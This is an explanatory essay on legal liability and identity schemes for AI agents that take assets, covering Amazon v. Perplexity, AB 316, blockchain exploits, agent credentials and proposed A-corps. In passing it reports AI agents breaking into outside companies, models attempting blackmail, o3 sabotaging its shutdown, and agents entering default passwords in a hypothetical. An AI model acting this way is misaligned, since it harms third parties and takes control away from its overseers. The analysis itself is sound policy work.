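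What anyone at A knew hardly matters in contract law. If A's agent agreed to do a job for B and then did not do it, A is in breach. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that a US statute of 2000 already covers "electronic agents", programs that act without human review. Under the statute, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because such a program made it, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Courts still have to decide when an action is attributable. Baker McKenzie suggests looking at the permissions and credentials that a company gave its agent and at how the company presented the agent's authority to others. Contract law doesn't help B if A's agent used a leaked password, because A and B then probably have contracts only with the marketplace and not with each other.

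Companies have had little success in denying responsibility for software that deals with their customers. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

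If A still has the 100 credits, B can also claim unjust enrichment, which requires A to give up a benefit it received at B's expense without legal justification. This claim does not depend on what anyone at A knew or foresaw, but it only returns the credits. Punitive damages and criminal penalties would supply the further penalty F in the expected sanction, but they generally require a guilty mind or something close to it. If a principal left its agent to find its own methods, F may therefore be near zero, which is too little to deter taking unless legal costs and a damaged reputation make up the difference.

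### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important ruling so far on who answers for an AI agent is Judge Smith's (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, a case about online shopping. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the ruling, the browser runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

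Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and it repeated this afterwards. Software identifies itself to a website with a label called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant send one that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

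On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had earlier called the matter a close call, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained. The legal site Mondaq explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held that this violated the CFAA. By the same reasoning, a shopper's permission could not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order while it heard the appeal.

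On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Smith's opinion depends on the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court had interpreted in 2021 as entering a computer system or a part of it. The user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, and the Assistant helped the user operate that browser. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On this record, the shopper was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, and Perplexity probably had not broken the statute. Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court in that case had assumed without discussion that the company had accessed Facebook.

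He was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it in favour of the defendant. He added that if Perplexity were an intruder, ordinary shoppers who used it might face criminal charges for helping it. The claim under California law failed in the same way. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. It consisted largely of worries about a worse shopping experience and of security risks that, according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert had not fully reproduced.

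The panel did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, or whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A National Law Review commentary lists facts that could change the result, such as the AI provider's own servers connecting to the site, or the agent acting without a specific instruction from its user. Many agents fit one of those descriptions better than the Assistant does.

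Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, August 2026), and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The judge later cut back the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). The case has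 therefore not produced a final judgment on liability.

Amazon has meanwhile turned to its contract terms. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, saying that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that those conditions bind the shopper who opened the account, not Meta. Amazon can therefore enforce them against its customers, whom it presumably does not want to sue, but its complaints are about Meta.

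The ruling suggests that when one agent takes from another, responsibility falls on the principal who uses the agent rather than the company that supplies it. This works well if the principal ordered the taking. But if A's agent broke into B's account on its own initiative, there may be nobody who violated the CFAA, because the agent is not a person, its supplier may not have "accessed" anything, and A did not intend the break-in. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a similar view of the summer's incidents in which agents under test broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face. On that view, charges are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. A would be in a weaker position if it learned of the first break-in and left the agent running.

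### California's AB 316

In California, A cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A statute known as AB 316 has barred that defence since 1 January 2026 for any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system. Baker McKenzie reads the statute as rejecting the idea that an AI's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability.

AB 316 does not create liability, so B still has to prove every element of a claim. The statute also expressly preserves A's other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If B sues in negligence, A cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable firm would have expected false invoices from such an agent, or that the agent's developer was more to blame. The foreseeability argument may sound much like the forbidden one, because when a firm did not expect something,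 the usual reason is that the agent came up with it. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

The statute most helps a victim who can already prove carelessness, because it stops the defendant from arguing that the AI was an independent wrongdoer whose choice excuses the defendant's own fault. It also covers developers, so B may be able to sue the developer if A has no money. It does not help a claim for fraud or unauthorised access that fails because nobody intended the taking.

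### Takings that the code permits

Sending false invoices and using leaked passwords are plainly wrongful. But an agent may also end up with other people's assets through a sequence of moves that the software accepts and no written rule forbids. Two US prosecutions of humans over automated trading on blockchains have tested the law on this.

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg exploited Mango Markets, a platform where blockchain software handled token trades and loans without human approval. He used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the price of the platform's own token. He then bought the token on the outside exchanges from which the platform took its prices. The price shot up, and one of his accounts showed a huge profit. The software let him borrow against that profit, and he withdrew about $110 million in other tokens. When the price fell back, the collateral was worth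 far less than the loans. Eisenberg said publicly that he had been "using the protocol as designed", and he returned about $67 million in a deal with the platform's token holders.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions because the prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, so his ruling leaves open whether the trades were manipulation. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because fraud requires a false statement and the prosecutors had not proved one. The platform had no rules against what Eisenberg did and had not required him to promise repayment.

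The case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno comes closer to one agent taking from another, because the money came from trading bots. On the Ethereum blockchain, computers called validators add a block of transactions about every twelve seconds. Some traders run bots that look for a pending purchase, buy the same token just before it and sell just after, at the original buyer's expense. According to the prosecutors, the brothers, who ran validators, used bait transactions in April 2023 to lure such bots into buying thinly traded tokens. They then sent a false signature to a relay, the software that hides a block's contents until a validator has committed to it. This let them see the block early and rearrange its transactions. The bots' owners lost about $25 million.

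The defence argued that the brothers had outwitted predatory traders in a market that had no rule against what they did. In November 2025 the judge declared a mistrial because the jurors could not agree, and the prosecutors then asked for a second trial. They had a stronger basis for alleging deception than in Eisenberg's case, because the false signature was arguably an untrue statement, even though only a machine received it.

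These outcomes show how unclear property rights can be when the code is the only rule. In Robson and Skaperdas's model of litigation, such unclear rights correspond to a presumption φ close to one half, where the parties spend the most on arguing. The outcomes do not make such takings lawful, and a victim who sues for money faces a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor and may not need to prove a lie. A marketplace operator can easily make the rights much clearer by stating in its terms that nobody may keep what they gain by exploiting a flaw. If Mango Markets had included such a term, the taking would have been a breach of contract by anyone who had agreed to it, even though the software accepted the transaction. Enforcing the term would still have required identifying the taker.

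### Does the law need new rules for agents?

Legal scholars disagree about how well existing tools can handle these problems. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) compares AI agents with human agents such as employees and brokers, who may know more than their principals, exceed their authority or serve their own interests. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may fail for AI agents, which make decisions that humans cannot interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

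Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user does not specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask permission, or whether it may pass work on to other agents. A human employee would fill many of these gaps from a sense of what is normal and a wish to avoid dismissal or prison. An AI agent has no salary or liberty to lose, although its training may lead it to behave as cautiously as if it did. Kolt concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure built around inclusivity, visibility and liability.

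In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh raise the related problem of acts that nobody could foresee. If liability depends on foreseeability, the principal has no legal reason to guard against such acts, and the victim has no claim when they happen. A legislature could make principals strictly liable for whatever their agents take. Victims could then recover their losses from principals who have the money, and principals would be discouraged from using agents whose behaviour they cannot predict.

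Desai and Riedl think Kolt starts from the wrong remedies, because AI agents are software and it is a mistake to discipline them with incentives and penalties made for people. Agency law is still useful, they think, as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. An agent usually reaches other companies' systems through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that the other system accepts. If the marketplace's server does not accept requests to move credits out of another user's account, the agent cannot move them. Desai and Riedl note that online retail in the United States, worth more than $1 trillion, already depends on such techniques to verify remote transactions and manage bots.

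They also reply to Kolt that software allows closer monitoring than is possible between humans. They find his principles too broad for an engineer to build from. They worry that treating software as a legal agent could lead to legal personhood for it, which companies could use to avoid liability. What Air Canada tried to argue gives that worry some support.

Kolt's emphasis on uninterpretable decisions suggests an objection to relying on monitoring. A complete log of an agent's actions may help B prove its case afterwards, but it does not let A judge ten thousand decisions an hour as they happen. But the law only needs to give A a reason to restrict what the agent can do, and a firm with assets responds to liability whether or not its software does. The objection is strongest where A could not have prevented the taking.

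The argument from APIs depends on how agents connect to sites. Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator as typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser much as a human does, and Comet's Assistant likewise worked through the shopper's own browser. According to Search Engine Journal, Meta has said that Muse's browsing will appear as the user's own activity. A site cannot apply special rules to agents that it cannot tell from customers. Yet Amazon detected Muse and blocked it less than two weeks after its launch, so a site may still be able to control an agent that browses as a customer would.

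Desai and Riedl would also train agents in the duties of loyalty that human agents owe their principals. This would protect A from its own agent, but it wouldn't protect B, because even a perfectly loyal agent might take B's credits to benefit A. Desai and Riedl recognise that computer science has neglected third parties, and criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals. To protect B, developers would have to train agents to respect other people's property even when taking it would benefit their principals.

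Software design also shares a weakness with negligence liability, because both depend on somebody having anticipated the danger. A server can block the requests its designers thought to forbid, but Mango Markets' software worked as written and accepted every step Eisenberg took.

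## Identifying agents and the people behind them

Before firm B can sue firm A over the missing credits, it has to find out which agent took them and who the agent was acting for.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) separates the problem of identifying the people behind an AI agent from that of identifying the agent itself. Thin identity links an agent's action to a human or corporate principal, much like a bank's record of who owns an account. Thick identity distinguishes one persistent agent from another, so that sanctions can apply to the agent itself. A thick identifier has to last and to pick out a set of AI processes that pursue the same coherent goals. A model's name would last, but it would not meet the second requirement, because copies of one model may work for rival firms.

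### The home-network story

Arbel and colleagues illustrate both problems with a story set in 2030. A user lets a future version of Claude speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of the agents consult a service built on GPT-7, and a group of small open-source Qwen agents probe the router and nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, because some AI process found a weakness and entered default passwords.

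The user tries to find out which one. The Qwen agents, which stopped running months ago, had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service that claims its AIs only relay users' data. Something that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody claims it. The story may involve one Claude agent, eighteen, or a single agent made up of Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen processes.

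Ordinary investigations rely on a suspect having one body, which is in one place and continues to exist. An AI agent can be copied, and evidence that fits one copy fits all of them. An agent can also divide an act among several processes, so that one finds a weakness, another enters a password and a third approves a route. When a process ends, its memory may be lost, along with the record of who gave it instructions. Even an agent that keeps running may receive new weights, instructions and memories until little of the original is left.

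Thin identity could still work despite this. If every request had carried a signature traceable to a principal, the FBI would not need to know how many Claudes there were. But Arbel and colleagues point out that principals have a reason to avoid such signatures, since even a careful user risks liability for an agent's mistakes. Starting a new copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company.

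### Why a known principal may not be enough

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need thick identity even where thin identity works. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI agents make decisions that their principals neither choose nor foresee.
2. Principals cannot check every decision without losing the benefit of using an agent.
3. Penalties on principals therefore leave some harmful acts undeterred.
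4. Agents adjust to costs, so a penalty that obstructs an agent's goals can change what it does.
5. A penalty has this effect only if it falls on the agent whose goals led to the act.

For the first step, they point out that an agent's goals result from its training, its developer's instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, and no single person controls all of these. In simulations where an AI model's goals conflicted with its instructions, some models attempted blackmail without being asked to. They support the second and third steps with a comparison. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a killing spree, the law may hold Wal-Mart liable for careless hiring, but it would be perverse if the law could not also punish the employee, who could most easily have prevented the crime.

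The fifth step relies on a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and pass her property to Betty before a court can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI model could be related in either way, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

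The third step of the argument is weak when the principal has money and a court can reach it. Under strict liability, that principal would have reason to keep its agent away from billing, and could do so without predicting any false invoice. Arbel and colleagues have a better case when the principal is abroad, dead or unable to pay.

The evidence for the fourth step is mixed. Arbel and colleagues note that agents already switch methods when one proves slow or costly, and have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which models behaved like textbook economic agents, but also research that raises doubts about whether their preferences are stable. Arbel and colleagues also describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to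 allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down. If a small change in wording can affect behavior that much, it is hard to predict how an agent will respond to a fine.

### How a credential works

A technical identity scheme tries to supply at least the thin link. Suppose A wants its agent to be recognisable on the marketplace.

1. **Key pair.** A's software generates two mathematically matched numbers. The agent keeps the private key secret, and A publishes the public key.
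2. **Signed request.** When the agent asks to move 100 credits, its software uses the private key to compute a signature over the request, including the time and a number that it uses only once.
3. **Check.** The marketplace tests the signature with the public key. The test fails if someone used another private key or changed the amount. The time and the single-use number prevent a thief from copying the whole message and sending it again.
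4. **Registry.** The marketplace looks up the public key in a register, which lists A as the principal. A registrar should have checked A's identity before making the entry.
5. **Revocation.** If a thief copies the private key or A withdraws the agent's authority, A or the registrar marks the key as invalid. Anyone who consults the register will then reject it.

Arbel and colleagues also propose narrower credentials. One copy of an agent might hold a token that lets it read network settings, while another copy's token allows purchases of up to $100. Each token can be traced through the chain of delegation to the main key, so an investigator can find out who authorised an act without deciding how many agents there were.

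The registry does not have to belong to a government or a company. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes decentralised identifiers, which anyone can create from a public key. Issuers, such as auditors or regulators, sign statements about the holder. A shared register, often a blockchain, stores the identifiers and the list of revocations.

Browsers already use similar certificates to check websites, and Arbel and colleagues expect a check on an agent to take about 100 to 300 milliseconds. But the cryptography proves only that whoever sent the request controlled the private key. The link to A comes from the fourth step, which is only as reliable as the registrar's checks. If someone steals the key, revocation doesn't undo anything the thief did before A noticed.

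### Schemes in use and in preparation

Several schemes already apply this method to agents. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, under which bots sign their requests to websites and their operators publish the public keys. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, took up the idea, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. Such a signature would have given Amazon the disclosure it wanted from Perplexity's undeclared agent. But it identifies only the company that runs the agent, so a victim needs the company's records to find the user who instructed it.

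Mastercard introduced Agent Pay and Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in the same year. Both let merchants recognise agents that the card network has approved. Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. These schemes link an agent to a person more strongly, because the bank that issued the card has already checked the customer's identity. However, they cover only card purchases.

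ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent an entry in a public register, and other users can link feedback about the agent's work to that entry. The standard's registers went live in January 2026. Anyone can add an agent without giving a legal name, so an entry can provide a lasting record without identifying the agent's principal. The number of entries is a poor measure of adoption because one person can create thousands of them.

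In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still gathering views, and its AI centre planned "listening sessions" for April before issuing any concrete guidance, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. In July, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced the AI AGENT Act, a bill that would create a register of trusted consumer agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these agents would need a user's documented, limited and revocable permission and would have to keep records of their actions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that NIST would have to find or develop standards for delegating and revoking that permission and for verifying an agent's identity.

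The bill mainly gives agents an incentive to register. Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that the June draft would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers a month to admit agents that comply. The rule would not cover a small marketplace where firms' agents trade with one another.

| Scheme | Status | What a valid credential shows | What it leaves open |
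|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | In use since 2025, voluntary | The request came from the holder of a key that a named operator published | Which user gave the instruction |
| Card networks' agent credentials | Introduced in 2025, voluntary | The network recognises the agent and a card account stands behind the purchase | Whether the cardholder wanted this particular purchase |
| ERC-8004 registers | Live since January 2026, voluntary | Someone controls the blockchain account that holds the entry | Who that is, and which model is running |
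| AI AGENT Act register | Bill announced in July 2026 | The agent has met the conditions for registration | Whether its user could pay for any harm |

None of these credentials shows that an agent will behave well, or that its principal could pay a judgment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar limit in the main protocols that let agents use tools and communicate with one another. These protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority.

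A valid credential may no longer belong to the agent it was issued to. Ramil and colleagues describe a principal who registers an agent, lets it build a good reputation and then runs a malicious model under the same identifier. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes tying registration to a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights and design. Any change to the model would change the hash and suspend the agent's certificate until the agent passed a new audit. Baxi would also have certificates lose force over time and add random checks.

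A principal can register the hash of a harmless model and use another unless someone verifies which model is running. Ramil and colleagues would therefore also compare the agent's behaviour with its registered profile. This might catch a crude substitution but could miss a model that behaves normally until it finds a large account to empty. The hash also doesn't cover the principal's instructions, and a model that is honest when asked for a sales report may be dishonest when asked for stolen credits.

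### Agents without a traceable principal

Unidentified agents are the hard case for enforcement, and the simplest way for an agent to stay unidentified is not to register. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why demand from trading partners won't make registration universal. Victims of accidents and break-ins never chose to deal with the agent. Some agents will present false credentials. Some buyers and sellers prefer secrecy because their own business is illegal. Others don't want to pay for checks that might drive away customers.

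A second way is to register under a false or empty sponsor. The entry may name a real company with no assets and an unknown owner. According to Arbel and colleagues, Delaware lets people form a limited liability company with little more than the address of its registered office and the name and address of an agent who accepts legal papers. As of March 2025, federal rules exempted US-created companies from reporting their true owners. B could trace the signature to such a company and still not learn who had its credits.

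A stolen credential is worse in that it leads to the wrong person. If a thief uses the private key of C's agent to take B's credits, every check succeeds and the register names C. C then has to prove that someone else used the key. This is the Anna and Betty problem with humans behind the agents.

The fourth difficulty is that one principal can hold many valid identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register new identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, so their framework ties each agent to an accountable human. If that link is weak, expelling an agent from a marketplace does little to deter its principal, who can return under another identity.

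A marketplace can exclude such agents or catch them. It can exclude them by refusing requests without a valid credential, which raises the secure share σ and doesn't require learning who sent the requests. Catching a taker raises q, the chance that a sanction follows, but requires the marketplace or a court to connect the agent with someone afterward. Courts in some countries accept suits against unknown persons, and a company that rents out computing power may know who paid for it, but both routes start from clues the agent left behind.

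Excluding unidentified agents takes less effort than tracing them, and it works even against takers nobody could trace. It fails when a taker can get in without using its own identity. An agent that logs in with another user's leaked password looks like that user. An agent that works through an ordinary browser may pass as a human customer, and Arbel and colleagues would impose no new checks on humans. Exclusion also pushes takers towards places that don't check identity, and it shuts out honest agents whose principals have no accepted form of identification.

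A deposit can protect a marketplace even if the operator can't tell how many accounts belong to one person. Suppose no account can take more than 100 credits before the operator reviews it, and the review discovers half of all takings. If each account must deposit 100 credits, which the operator keeps if it discovers a taking, the deposit serves as the penalty F and removes the average profit. A principal with fifty accounts must deposit 5,000 credits, so extra identities give no advantage. Honest agents must also leave their credits tied up for as long as they trade.

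### Reputation without a state

Traders have often protected one another by keeping records. When others hear that a merchant has cheated, they stop dealing with him, and he is punished without a court by losing future trade. Hadfield and Koh note that private arrangements of this kind played a significant part in the growth of commerce before modern regulation. Agents could protect one another in the same way if they keep one identity long enough to have a reputation worth losing.

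As an illustration, suppose an agent earns 10 credits a day from honest work and values tomorrow's credits at 0.95 of today's, perhaps because its principal may shut it down. Its future earnings are then worth

10 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 190.

If stealing 100 credits would certainly end an agent's career, the theft is unprofitable. But if the agent can return under a new name and find customers after only five days without income, the theft costs it only about 43 credits in lost earnings and becomes profitable. To deter it, the marketplace would have to keep every newcomer out of work for at least fifteen days, so honest newcomers would also lose income because new identities are easy to get.

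The record also has to be accurate. Hadfield and Koh report a result by the economist Harry Pei on communities whose members can manipulate their own records. Cooperation always breaks down if the members are long-lived, but can sometimes survive if they live for a medium length of time. This is surprising, because a longer future usually makes a good reputation more valuable. One plausible reason is that long-lived members also gain more from cleaning up a bad record. If they all have reason to do so, a trading partner learns very little from a clean one.

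Pei's result is directly relevant to AI agents because a program can run for years and may have access to the files that describe its past. The result is a strong reason to keep records with the marketplace or in a log that nobody can edit, instead of with the agent or its principal. That would stop an agent from deleting complaints, but it wouldn't stop the agent from posting praise under its other identities or a principal from selling a well-regarded account to a thief. Hadfield and Koh raise the idea of a market for reputation, in which agents could trade their records openly.

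It is also unclear how long a bad mark should stay on an agent's record. The agent may have broken a contract by accident, and its principal may since have replaced the model. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which erasing some records benefits certain traders, and other research in which it keeps everyone from crowding towards a few agents with long, favourable histories. A marketplace could let old complaints expire on a fixed schedule without letting agents choose what to delete.

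### The A-corp

Reputation gives an agent something to lose, but it doesn't compensate the victim. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form that would do both, called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would be owned by humans and run by AIs, and it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law would require it to disclose its owners and to record any change of ownership publicly.

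The human owner gives a managing AI the company's main private key, and the manager can issue limited tokens to other AIs, as in the scheme above. An AI's act counts as the A-corp's if and only if it is done with a valid token. The company can't avoid liability by arguing that a subordinate AI exceeded its role. The victim of a taking would then know whom to sue and could collect from the company's assets.

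A-corps supply thin identity through their registered owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint. An agent needs resources for almost any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. If A-corps hold those resources, an AI with a company's main key has a strong reason to guard it. It will share full control only with AIs that have the same goals, and it will give the rest tokens that grant limited access. If it chooses badly, other AIs will spend the company's money on their own projects, and the company will eventually fail. The companies that survive should be those with coherent goals, so the state would not have to work out which AI processes belong together.

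The A-corp approach depends largely on whether A-corps control the resources that AIs use. An AI that can use stolen computing power, or hold cryptocurrency with its own key, can get resources without an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues reply that sellers of computing power would prefer customers they can sue. They also propose eventually requiring AIs that act in public to register, and requiring businesses to verify agents' credentials, possibly with joint liability for businesses that fail to do so. These measures would reduce the alternatives to A-corps, but a seller who is already breaking the law has little reason to comply.

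Selection also favours coherent companies, whether or not they are honest. An A-corp that steals efficiently and is rarely caught will have more resources than a rival that trades fairly. The A-corp therefore provides an identity and a fund to collect from, but something else must create the risk of a sanction.

The fund may be small. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose only what the company holds. If an A-corp with 200 credits takes 1,000 and passes them to its owner, the victim may recover only the original 200. Existing law lets courts reverse some such transfers and hold owners personally liable when they have given a company too little capital or used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Without such measures, owners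 could use A-corps to shield themselves from liability, as Desai and Riedl fear.

Arbel and colleagues also answer several broader objections:

- **AIs have no desires or fears for a penalty to work on.** They reply that an agent only has to behave as if it pursues goals. A program that needs money to finish a task can change its plan when a fine would leave it without money, whether or not it feels anything.
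- **A hostile AI could behave well until it had enough resources to stop.** They answer that it would seek resources anyway, and that the law can see and confiscate what an A-corp holds. They also expect A-corps that profit from trade to help resist one that turns against the legal order. That expectation is speculative, since the others might find it more profitable to join in.
- **AIs might come to control much of the economy.** They reply that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This relies on human voters keeping political power while economic power moves elsewhere.
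- **AIs could create a new A-corp for every risky act.** They expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage this. The size of those requirements would matter greatly, since a fee of a few dollars would not deter anyone from a theft of thousands.

Recognising A-corps in law may be a smaller step than it sounds, because Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software governs on behalf of their members. But Arbel and colleagues would not build A-corps on a blockchain, because blockchain systems often aim to provide the anonymity that A-corps are meant to end.

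### The privacy cost of registration

If every agent had to register, people would lose some of the privacy they now have in ordinary transactions. A person's agents might buy medicine, contact a lawyer and donate to a political group. If all three actions carried the same identifier, anyone who obtained the records could connect them.

Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to a credit card. A shop learns that the card is valid, but only the bank knows who the customer is, unless a court or investigator compels it to disclose the name. They would apply the same rule to an A-corp's credential. This is hard to reconcile with their demand for transparent ownership. If anyone can look up an A-corp's owner in a public register, no one needs to compel disclosure. The comparison holds only if the registrar keeps the owners' names confidential and releases them under legal process.

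According to Biometric Update, the draft AI AGENT Act would stop registered agents from selling people's data or using it for advertising or profiling. That would protect users from the companies that run their agents, but not from a government that searches the register. Hadfield and Koh recall that the Qin state in ancient China imposed surnames to make it easier to tax people, conscript them and make them do forced labour.

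A principal could use a different identifier with each shop or service, and only the registrar would know that the identifiers belonged to the same principal. This would prevent shops from combining their records, but it would also let a dishonest principal escape a bad reputation by moving to another marketplace. To prevent this, the registrar could tell a marketplace whether a new applicant has been expelled elsewhere without giving a name. The registrar would still hold a list of everyone's agents, which a thief who broke in could use to find accounts worth robbing.

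## What courts can do after a taking

Suppose firm A's agent drains $50,000 in tokens from a wallet that firm B's agent uses. B can go to a civil court to get the money back, but the court won't act until B starts a case, and it relies on other people to carry out its orders. The table shows the usual route in England and the United States.

| Step | What B has to show | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
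| Evidence | The tokens were B's, B did not agree to the transfer, and they went to a particular address | Nobody yet, though A must keep relevant records once it expects a lawsuit |
| Filing | A legal ground for the claim, and a defendant whom B can name or describe | The defendant, who must respond or risk losing by default |
| Disclosure order | Someone wronged B, and an exchange or hosting company probably knows who | The exchange or host |
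| Freezing order | A plausible claim and a real risk that the assets will disappear | The defendant, and any exchange or bank that has notice of the order |
| Judgment | The claim is more likely true than not, or the defendant never responded | The defendant |
| Seizure | An unpaid judgment and an asset that belongs to the defendant | Banks, exchanges and court officers |

### From evidence to seizure

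A blockchain records where tokens went, but not whether B agreed to send them, so A may claim that B's agent used them to buy something. *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) outlines a podcast in which Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and the law professor David Hoffman discuss how hard it is to prove what an agent agreed to. B's best evidence is the instruction it gave its agent and a log of what the agent did, preferably one that B could not have edited.

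Filing a claim costs little compared with the later steps. An English court charges 5 per cent of a claim this size, which is £2,000 on £40,000. A US federal court charges $405, but it hears ordinary disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. B would therefore have to sue in state court unless it had a claim under a federal statute.

If B knows only the address that received the tokens, it needs a disclosure order. English courts can order a company that was innocently involved in the wrongdoing to name the wrongdoer (a Norwich Pharmacal order), or order a bank or exchange to reveal where the money went (a Bankers Trust order). B normally pays the company's costs. In the United States, B would use a subpoena. A hosting company can then name its customer, but a federal privacy statute generally stops it from giving a private plaintiff the contents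 of the customer's communications. If the statute covers the messages between A and its agent, B will have to get them from A.

B should ask for a freezing order at the same time, without warning A. B usually has to promise to compensate A if the order turns out to be wrong. English courts can freeze the particular tokens B says it owns (a proprietary injunction) or A's assets generally, up to the value of the claim. US federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's assets before judgment to secure an ordinary claim for money, so B does better there to claim the tokens themselves or rely on state law.

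A judgment turns B's claim into a debt. If A doesn't pay, B can have A's bank or exchange pay the debt from A's account. If A holds the tokens in self-custody, meaning that A itself controls the cryptographic key, no intermediary can hand them over. A judge can then fine or imprison the people who run A if they refuse to transfer the tokens, but only if B has found them.

In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), the High Court of Justice quickly gave an English insurer legal protection for about 88 per cent of a ransom, before the insurer had recovered the coins or knew who had taken them. A hacker had encrypted a customer's computers in October 2019, and the insurer paid 109.25 bitcoins, worth $950,000. It traced 96 of them to an address linked to the exchange Bitfinex. In December Mr Justice Bryan heard the case in private, because publicity might have prompted the hacker to move the coins. He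 accepted that bitcoins were property, granted a proprietary injunction over the 96 and ordered the defendants to provide information. The aim was for Bitfinex to identify whoever now held the coins, and for that person to identify the hacker. He postponed the requests for a general freezing order and for separate disclosure orders against the exchange, noting that earlier judges had disagreed about whether such disclosure orders could be made against a company abroad.

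### Defendants without names

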